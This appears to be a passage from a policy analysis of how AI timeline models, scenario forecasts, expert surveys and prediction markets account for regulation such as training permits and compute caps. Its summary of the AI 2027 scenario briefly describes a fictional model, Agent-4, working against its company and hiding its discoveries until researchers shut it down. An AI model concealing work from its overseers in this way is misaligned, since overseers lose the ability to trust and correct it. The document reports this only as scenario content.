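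Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or "is deliberately slowed". He describes what a wall might look like but doesn't describe a deliberate slowdown. He gives ranges for most inputs but only one path for compute, so his sensitivity test doesn't show the effect of a compute cap. At his starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, that rate would fall to fivefold, even before counting any effect on research. Each tenfold gain would then take about 17 months instead of 11.

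*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

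Their main text doesn't mention regulation, but their method is well suited to modeling it. Their web app converts any compute path into a path for time horizons, so a user could enter a compute path that flattens when a law takes effect. The AI Futures Project's model also sets an effective compute requirement, in its case for the automated coder, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

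### Barnett's allowance for regulation

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, explicitly allowed for regulation in *Updating my AI timelines*, a December 2022 post. He had built a model with a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, whose arrival he defined as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30 per cent, or an event of similar importance. He had once imagined that regulation would cause a 20-year delay, but now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable.

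Barnett's overall median for transformative AI was 2047, ten years later than his model's. Regulation explains only part of that gap, which also accounts for possible unrelated catastrophes and a 15 per cent chance that he was fundamentally wrong. If none of these applied, he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039.

Barnett's estimate of a 3 to 10 year delay is a judgement added to the model's result, and it covers every kind of regulation. His milestone is world output growing by 30 per cent in a year, which requires people to use AI widely, so a law that kept AI out of many jobs could delay it without restricting training. He thought AI could be highly capable and dangerous well before then. His figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a training permit would delay a milestone such as the automated coder.

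| Treatment of regulation | Model or study | Main inputs | Output | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit setting or allowance | GATE | Investment, research returns, compute needed for automation | Paths for automation and growth | Optional cap or tax; rules on occupations left out |
| Explicit setting or allowance | Barnett | Compute-based model plus judgement | Median 2037 from the model, 2047 overall | Delay of 3 to 10 years |
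| Named but outside the calculation | Cunningham and colleagues | Research returns, AI's effect on research, algorithmic efficiency | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Could slow or stop an acceleration |
| Named but outside the calculation | METR | Compute, labour, software efficiency | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 | Exception if progress "is deliberately slowed" |
| Named but outside the calculation | Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Trends in compute, investment, data and energy | Growth likely to continue to 2030 | A credible reason for leaving the trend |
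| No separate input | Cotra | Biological anchors, spending, chip prices, algorithms | Median 2050 | Could enter only through other inputs |
| No separate input | Davidson | Effective compute and feedback from automation | Three years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Could enter only through other inputs |
| No separate input | Sevilla | Power, chips, data, latency | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | Technical limits only |
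| Not mentioned in the main text | Whitfill and colleagues | Training and experimental compute | Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 | Slowdown comes from OpenAI's projected spending |

### Where a permit would enter

A permit law could limit the size of the largest training run, delay developers, or reduce their spending. These changes affect different parts of the formula, and some have much larger effects than others.

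If the permit office refused every run above K FLOP, the physical size of the largest run would be S × H or K, whichever is smaller. The compute threshold in a permit law is not automatically such a cap, because an office that approved every application would not reduce the size of the largest run.

A waiting time moves the whole path later. If Larch had to finalize its plans and then wait six months for approval, the AI in the example would arrive in October 2030 instead of April. Larch could shorten the delay by applying before its chips arrived. But if each new model helps to build the next, the waits can add up to as much as 18 months over three successive runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a term for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, and a forecaster could add a permit's waiting time to it.

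A one-off cut in spending has little effect on when the AI arrives. Effective compute doubles about every three months, so if Larch spent half as much as planned on every run, the AI would arrive only about three months later. A reader of Barnett's post argued that a worldwide 100 per cent tax on AI chips would delay advanced AI by only months. Another participant gave a more than 10 per cent chance to controls that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99 per cent. In the Larch example, a 99 per cent cut would delay the AI by less than two years if growth then continued at the old rate.

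A lasting fall in the growth rate of spending causes a longer delay. If spending rose by half each year instead of tripling, the AI would arrive 15 months later, in July 2031. The delay would be longer for a more demanding capability.

### The example with a cap at 10^26 FLOP

If every government refused to permit training runs above 10^26 FLOP from the start of 2027, the largest run would immediately shrink to a third of its previous size. More money and cheaper chips could no longer enlarge it, but algorithms would still improve threefold a year.

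| Start of year | Largest run without a cap (FLOP) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute without a cap | Effective compute with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 9 | 4.3 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 27 | 5.2 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 2031 | 7.7 × 10^28 | 81 | 6.2 × 10^30 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

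With the cap, the wait is ln(10,000) / ln(3), or 8.4 years. The AI arrives in May 2035, about five years later than without the cap. The cap delays the capability but doesn't prevent it, unless the government lowers the threshold as algorithms improve.

Efficiency would keep improving because the cap applies to individual runs, and developers do much of their research in smaller runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the rest. Developers could continue those experiments, and even run more of them, as long as each stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

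Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to the growth rate of OpenAI's compute. A rough calculation with their equations suggests that if training compute stopped growing but experimental compute did not, time horizons would double about every 14 months instead of every seven. If a law froze experimental compute too, time horizons would eventually stop growing in their model.

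#### How much depends on algorithms

The delay depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers can't measure directly. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues include 3-fold a year for pre-training and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. In 2020, Cotra assumed much slower progress of about 1.3-fold a year, with the required compute halving every two to three years.

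| Algorithmic improvement per year | Arrival without a cap | Arrival with a cap at 10^26 FLOP | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | March 2029 | January 2031 | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | April 2030 | May 2035 | 5.1 years |
| 1.3-fold | November 2031 | Early 2060 | 28 years |

The cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements work best in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found pre-training algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If a cap slowed progress from the higher rate to the lower one, the AI would arrive in 2049 instead of 2030. In the most extreme case Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute grows too, so the cap would permanently limit AI capabilities.

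The 2049 date is probably too late. A run of 10^26 FLOP is still far larger than most research runs, so the small-scale rate may not apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept scaling up. A long-lasting cap would give companies a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

AI-assisted research could further weaken the cap's effect. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes fixed training compute, so if AI systems met it, progress could speed up even under a cap. At 9 per cent a point, they don't meet it yet. A cap would therefore delay AI more if it took effect before they met the condition.

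Finally, the example assumes the cap applies everywhere. Suppose instead that only the United States adopts it, and that a foreign developer is one year behind Larch and growing just as fast. That developer would reach the capability in April 2031. The law would then delay the world's first such AI by only one year, although it would delay American developers by about five.

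## How scenario forecasts treat government intervention

A scenario forecast describes the future as a story, so its writers have to decide what governments do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The US government intervenes repeatedly in the story, but never through a training permit. The group also forecasts dates for AI milestones, and in August 2026 it clarified that these dates assume no government slows AI down. Other scenarios contain much longer slowdowns, mostly because their writers recommend them.

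### What the government does in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Its public model in late 2025 took 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A permit law with the bill's threshold would have covered OpenBrain's largest training runs, but Congress never passes one in the scenario.

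| Date in the story | Government action | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The president decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defence contract | None |
| July 2027 | Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but it has the president's support | None |
| August 2027 | Officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres | Could stop a run after a danger appears |
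| October 2027 | The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders | Could slow OpenBrain |
| November 2027, slowdown ending | The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five rivals | Ends their training; gives OpenBrain half the world's AI computing power |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Talks with China fail; the US tightens export controls and requires tracking hardware in chips | Restricts China's supply of chips |
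| July 2028, slowdown ending | The US and China agree on a treaty | New chips run only AI that complies with the treaty |

In AI 2027, most of the US government's measures until October 2027 protect OpenBrain's lead over China, whose spies have stolen one of the company's models. Officials know that the public dislikes AI, but they expect to lose to China if they stop its development. Then a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, may be working against the company. Many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, but in the slowdown ending, Congress passes only a few payments for people who have lost their jobs.

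The slowdown ending also includes the closest thing to prior approval, a rule that the full Oversight Committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave. The rule fails the test for a training permit because the committee approves a model's goals, not the start of a training run, and about half its members are technology executives.

A permit law would also be hard to apply to the training in the story. OpenBrain updates Agent-2, an earlier model, every day, and by June 2027 the company prefers near-continuous extra training to new giant runs. If the law required approval only before a run started, OpenBrain might need approval only once. Legislators could instead require, for example, new approval each time a model's total training computation doubled.

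### Two endings, four months apart

AI 2027 splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee decides what to do about OpenBrain's model Agent-4. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears about the model. Researchers then catch Agent-4 hiding its discoveries, shut it down and build a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. The replacement can speed up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

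The slowdown doesn't last long. American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to be seen as giving in. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a model that speeds up research 200-fold, and superintelligence arrives in April, only four months later than in the race ending. The treaty with China comes three months after superintelligence.

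Where readers choose an ending, the AI Futures Project gives no probability for either and recommends neither. It says it based the race ending on what seemed most plausible, then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to remain in control. This suggests that its writers thought the race ending more likely, but doesn't show by how much. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* goes further, calling the race ending the only realistic path because the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

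### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on a quantitative model and its forecasters' judgement. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which the group defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

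Like the compute-based models in the previous section, this one starts from an effective compute requirement. Since August 2026 it has estimated the requirement for the automated coder in three ways, which each forecaster weights separately:

- The time horizon of AI systems on coding tasks, as METR measures it.
- Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.
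- The annual revenue of the leading AI company.

The forecasters give uplift the most weight. A simplified version of that method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the wait in months is:

doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These imply a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The date depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic employees' own figure of 4, which is probably an overestimate, would move the date to spring 2027 if combined with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

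The group has moved its published dates both later and earlier. Editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December 2025 version of the model gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines were slightly shorter than before. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He thought the model's figures of 70 and nearly 90 per cent were too confident.

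The group also estimates that actual progress has been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### What the forecasts leave out

According to an appendix to the August update, the forecasts are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", for example "assuming that there isn't government intervention to slow down AI". A permit requirement that delayed or blocked large training runs would break this condition, as would a pause or an emergency stop order.

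The condition was new, or at least had not been stated before. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in the appendix the forecasters admit that they hadn't thought much about the question and that "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite". It is therefore unclear how far the April medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 already include such slowdowns, and a forecaster who adds a delay for regulation may count part of it twice.

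The group also publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, which are still conditional despite the name. Lifland adjusts the model's result for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Halstead adjusts for the possibility that AI systems become skilled faster than they become trustworthy, among other things. Neither lists an adjustment for laws or treaties, and the update contains no forecast of when the milestones will arrive that accounts for possible slowdowns.

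The forecasts still include economic limits, despite the words "technically feasible". The model uses trends in computing power, and its revenue method can allow for slower data-centre growth. Political limits could also affect the forecasts by accident. For instance, if a pre-deployment review kept a finished model from customers, the leading company's revenue would grow more slowly, which could cause the revenue method to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

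The August version makes it easier to study a permit law because it explicitly simulates the leading company's training run. According to the group, this lets the model predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A user could estimate the delay from a cap on training, but would still have to supply the probability that the cap is imposed.

### Scenarios with longer slowdowns

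The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 US election, and an international agreement follows in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the first steps are for each country to declare its computing infrastructure and for the whole world to temporarily pause new training runs. Governments then limit AI to the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, and another pause lasts until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

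The slowdown applies to AI capabilities but still allows rapid economic change. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A forecast of when AI will replace most workers could therefore be right in this scenario even if a forecast of superintelligence was off by ten years.

The initial pause is a temporary ban, not a permit requirement, but permits would become useful once training resumed. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, describes the plan as an international bargain over compute, meant to stop any state from suddenly redirecting a large cluster of chips to build superintelligence. Someone would have to check each large training run against the agreed limits, and a national permit office could do this before the run began.

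The scenario also considers a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* objects that the pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that it couldn't stop every secret project. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader preferred to let algorithms improve while governments heavily restricted the supply of computing power, which the reader thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader, responding to the plan, wrote that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. They disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the main uncertainty in the previous section's example of a cap.

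*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay. Its draft treaty would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, "potentially decades" later. Its writers don't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon and propose reaching it in stages.

A slowdown can also begin without a government decision. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, geopolitical tension and disappointing products discourage investors, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. A permit law would then have fewer large runs to restrict, and repealing it wouldn't restore the funding.

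| Scenario or proposal | What slows AI | Length of the slowdown | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Committee vote after a leak | Superintelligence four months later than in the race ending | An alternative, more hopeful ending |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Agreement between the US and China | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 | Recommendation |
| *AI 2040*, Plan S | Complete pause | Meant to be permanent; likely to collapse within years or decades | Alternative plan |
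| International agreement | Treaty, adopted in stages | Potentially decades | Proposal |
| Centre for Future Generations | Lack of private funding | Depends on investors | To inform policy |

None of these works gives a probability that governments will slow AI down. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* shows what its writers want, so it isn't evidence that a delay is likely.

### Whether forecasts should leave policy out

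The AI Futures Project briefly defends its condition, arguing that a forecast of the fastest feasible progress is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various slowdowns.

The argument for leaving government intervention out of a forecast is stronger when the readers are policymakers. Suppose a forecaster expects governments to agree on a slowdown in 2029 and therefore predicts superintelligence in 2040. Officials who see only the date may conclude that they have plenty of time and abandon the agreement, which would make the forecast wrong. An official deciding whether to support a permit law needs to know what would happen without one.

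Politics may also be harder to forecast than technology. When the group graded its predictions in August, its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, as measured by the survey it had chosen. It had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this. Combining such guesses with better-supported estimates of technical progress would make the two hard to separate for readers who disagreed about the politics.

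The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The Congressional Budget Office similarly projects the US federal budget on the assumption that current laws generally stay the same, but the AI Futures Project's condition is stricter. Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026 made AI progress slower than was technically feasible, although no law had changed. The group's dates therefore assume faster AI progress than a forecast based on current policy would.

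The main objection is that readers will remember the date and forget the condition attached to it. They have already overlooked a simpler qualification. The AI Futures Project chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, but its forecasters' medians were later. A person can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect the AI to arrive after 2029. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story.

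Many readers nevertheless took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. When the group published later dates, the Croatian site Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the destruction of humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) also presented the new dates as a change of mind, although it mentioned that the scenario was only one possibility and that its extinction ending came in 2030. The group added a clarification to *AI 2027* in November 2025 and published another in January 2026, which Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises as a correction of media reports. If readers missed the difference between a most likely year and a median, they will probably also miss a condition explained in an appendix.

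A conditional forecast is also harder to test. If a permit law passes and the automated coder arrives in 2033, Kokotajlo can reasonably say that his forecast no longer applied. But if companies only postpone a few training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the automated coder's delay came from those pauses and how much from mistakes in the forecasting model.

The assumption that no slowdown will occur matters more now than it did in April 2025, because slowing AI has become a serious political proposal. Zvi's newsletter *AI #197* (December 2026) discusses a second essay on pacing AI development by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which sets out five things that legislation should include. As a slowdown becomes more likely, a forecast that excludes it becomes less useful for predicting when AI will arrive.

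The defence is a convincing reason to publish a conditional forecast, but a weak one for publishing only that. The AI Futures Project could add a second date that allows for political delays, along with the probabilities behind it. Kokotajlo has already estimated at least one of them, since Lawfare reports that he has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

Forecasters who prefer to give only the conditional date can at least state the condition in the same sentence, so that a journalist who quotes the whole sentence includes the condition. For example, Zvi writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down".

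## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms assume about regulation

Some forecasting questions include the assumption that nothing disrupts AI research, while others require people to judge what governments will do. Suppose a researcher expects AI to reach a milestone in 2038 if nobody slows it down, but sees a 60 per cent chance of a permit law that would delay it until 2045. Asked for the year by which the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of being reached, she would answer 2038 if the question rules out disruption and 2045 if it doesn't.

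The longest-running survey of AI researchers includes wording that sets aside a possible slowdown. Two other prominent forecasts, one from a panel of experts and one from Metaculus users, have no such wording, so their dates should already account for the chance of a slowdown. The three median dates range from 2030 to 2050, but regulation probably explains little of that spread.

### "Major negative disruption"

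AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results of a survey that the group has run since 2016. The survey's main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, shortens this condition to "If science continues undisrupted".

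The researchers' 50 per cent year is now 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The 2016 round gave 2061, the 2022 round 2059 and the 2023 round 2047. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in those three rounds as nearly identical, so the 2042 date most likely rests on the same premise.

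It is unclear whether a permit law would count as a major negative disruption. The phrase suggests a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse, which would hurt science as a whole. A permit law would restrict one kind of experiment in one field, and most AI researchers could carry on with smaller runs. But an office that refused every run above 10^26 FLOP could delay AI by years, and a respondent could reasonably call that a major disruption to the research the question is about. It would be hard to call it a major disruption if the office took six months and then approved nearly everything.

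The word "negative" adds a value judgement. Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. In the latest survey, Portfolio reports, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Someone with that fear may consider a permit law good and so not rule it out when answering.

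Older wording was clearer about whether forecasts should account for regulation. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, quotes a previous questionnaire with the premise "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A permit law is not a global catastrophe, so respondents who expected such a law should have included its effect in their answers.

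AI Impacts also tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". This instruction excludes delays from laws on the use of AI, such as a ban on AI judges, but it is less helpful for training permits. If a company knows how to build a system but no government will let it train one, a respondent could call the system either feasible or infeasible.

The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before any member of Congress had proposed to halt large training runs and 21 months before AI Impacts published the results. Even those who overlooked the premise had little reason then to allow for a permit law, so the 2042 date is best treated as a forecast for a world without one.

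### The expert panel's AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes no assumption about disruption.

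The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they perform. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour for the same work.

Regulation could delay AGI under this definition in more ways than under AI Impacts' definition of machine intelligence:

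- A training permit could stop a developer from building the system.
- A pre-deployment review could keep a finished system off the market, and it would not count until it became commercially available.
- A cap on training could push developers towards models that do more computation for each answer, as OpenAI's o1-mini did. Such a model might match the professionals but cost more than the limit allows.

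The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' two forecasts gives an unconditional chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

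The condition also means that the 2050 median reflects only some regulatory delays. It would reflect a permit law that delayed AGI from 2045 to 2055, but not a ban on superintelligence that lasted past 2100, which would fall within the 20 per cent that the median leaves out. An expert who became more worried about a permanent ban could therefore lower the 80 per cent without changing the 2050 median.

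The same round included a question on what could enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers would be the best evidence of how seriously the panel takes regulation, but the institute's published highlights don't include them.

The AGI question also depends on what other panelists will think. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, objected that one of the panel's questions asked what panelists would say rather than what would be true. The institute then revised its description of the results. An expert might think that a system will qualify as AGI in 2045 but that most of her colleagues won't admit it until 2050. A law that kept the system away from outside testers could lengthen that lag.

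### The dates on Metaculus

Metaculus has two well-known questions on when general AI will arrive, each with roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. In October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests, and 8 November 2030 for a general one. The middle half of the forecast for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

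Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules for the general system, which require a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test. Human judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also show skill in robotics and do well on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming problems.

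These criteria don't exclude a government slowdown, so forecasters should account for how likely one is and how long it would probably last. However, a system counts once somebody has devised, tested and publicly announced it. A developer could announce a model before a pre-deployment review allowed customers to use it, so a review would delay this milestone less than the expert panel's. A requirement to get a permit before training could delay both milestones.

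Some evidence suggests that forecasters think about regulation. In October 2025, Metaculus's list of user-suggested "key factors" that could move a forecast included permit delays and export controls. The permits were probably for power lines and data centres, not training. Several entries had no votes, which suggests that few people used the list.

The movement of the median is more informative, though it is hard to interpret. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025. By October 2026 it had moved more than two and a half years earlier. Metaculus' date for the weakly general system was 23 June 2028 in June 2026, and by October it had moved over nine months earlier. During those four months, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and OpenAI paused some of its training. Forecasters either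 gave these events little weight or thought that faster technical progress outweighed them. The October dates predate the midterms, so they don't reflect the Democratic victory.

Carefully accounting for regulation may still barely change a forecaster's median. If the researcher in the opening example gave the permit law a 40 per cent chance instead of 60, her 50 per cent year would be 2038 with or without the premise. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance of a treaty between the US and China to limit AGI before 2030.

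A small chance of a long delay affects an average more than a median. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a 50-year delay moves the average date by two and a half years but hardly changes the median. Manifold's copy of the question shows an average date of 2036. Some of the gap between that and Metaculus' 2030 may come from the small chance of a very late arrival, whatever the cause.

### Questions that pair a restriction with a date

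A conditional pair is the most direct way to ask how much a law would delay AI. Forecasters give one date on the assumption that the law passes and another on the assumption that it does not. No platform appears to have such a pair for training permits. Two on Metaculus come fairly close, including the small question on US compute limits mentioned earlier:

| Condition | Milestone | Date if it happens | Date if it does not | Gap | Forecasters |
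|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts compute before 2026 | AI that can develop AI software | 13 July 2028 | 10 April 2027 | 15 months | 12 |
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | AGI | 16 May 2030 | 15 April 2028 | 25 months | 15 |

The first condition was about legal limits on how much computing hardware a person or company may own, so a training permit might not have met it. According to the background text on Manifold, such limits could also arise from concern about cryptocurrency or the environment. The second condition was about voluntary restraint by companies.

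Neither event happened, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts for the restricted branch in both cases, and nobody will learn how accurate they were. Forecasters usually know when they answer that annulment is likely, so they have little reason to work hard on forecasts that will probably never earn them points.

The second pair also shows how much the forecast dates depend on who answers. The 15 forecasters' overall median for AGI must lie between the two branch dates, April 2028 and May 2030, whatever chance they gave to restraint by the labs. In August 2025, the median of the 1,741 people on the main AGI question was July 2032, more than two years later than the *restricted* branch. The 15 expected faster AI progress than the larger group, or had not updated their forecasts for some time.

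#### Why the gap is not the delay caused by a law

A government is more likely to restrict AI if AI is advancing quickly, and forecasters on Metaculus seem to agree. In a pair of conditional questions, 52 people put the chance of US limits on compute before 2050 at 30 per cent if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and at 15 per cent if they don't.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that machines match humans by 2040. The overall chance that the US restricts compute before 2050 is then 22.5 per cent, and two thirds of that comes from cases in which machines match humans by 2040. Learning only that the US restricted compute before 2050 would therefore raise the chance of a match by 2040 to 67 per cent, and learning that it did not would lower it to 45 per cent. This is because rapid progress makes restrictions more likely, and some would come only after machines had caught up, not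 because restrictions speed AI up.

The same effect could have shrunk the gaps of 15 and 25 months. People who imagine Congress limiting compute by the end of 2025 may also assume that AI had become alarmingly capable by then, which would make their forecast date for the restricted branch earlier. The restriction itself would then cause a delay longer than the gap. But with 12 and 15 forecasters, one or two unusual answers could affect the gaps just as much.

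### Why subtracting one forecast from another fails

Subtracting a forecast that assumes no slowdown from one that allows for a slowdown is not a reliable way to estimate the expected regulatory delay. Subtracting AI Impacts' 2042 from the expert panel's 2050 gives a plausible eight years, but subtracting it from Metaculus' 2030 gives minus 12 years, which would mean that the possibility of regulation makes AI arrive sooner.

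| Forecast | When people answered | Slowdowns | Milestone | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | Assumes no major negative disruption | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Included, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Beats 90 per cent of professionals in non-physical work | 2050 |
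| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Included, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | Included | Passes an easier set of tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | Included | Passes conversation, robotics, exam and programming tests | November 2030 |

The way a survey defines automation can move its forecast by decades. When AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, respondents' 50 per cent year was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every *task*. That gap is several times the 3 to 10 years that Barnett allowed for regulation. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of it. Differences between respondents probably don't explain it if AI Impacts gave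 each participant a random subset of the questions, as it did in 2022.

The choice of respondents matters nearly as much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, compares both groups' AGI dates with the Metaculus community's, using similar criteria. The superforecasters gave 2060, the experts 2046 and the Metaculus community 2040. These dates differ by up to 20 years, although none of the groups had to assume there would be no regulation.

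The AI Impacts and Metaculus groups each have their own bias. AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. The survey team thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people already interested in AGI may be more common there.

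The expert panel may also expect slower technical progress. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of that year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success on METR's measure. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. New laws had little time to affect progress that year, so any caution in the forecast was probably about the technology. The same caution could explain much of the gap between 2050 and 2030.

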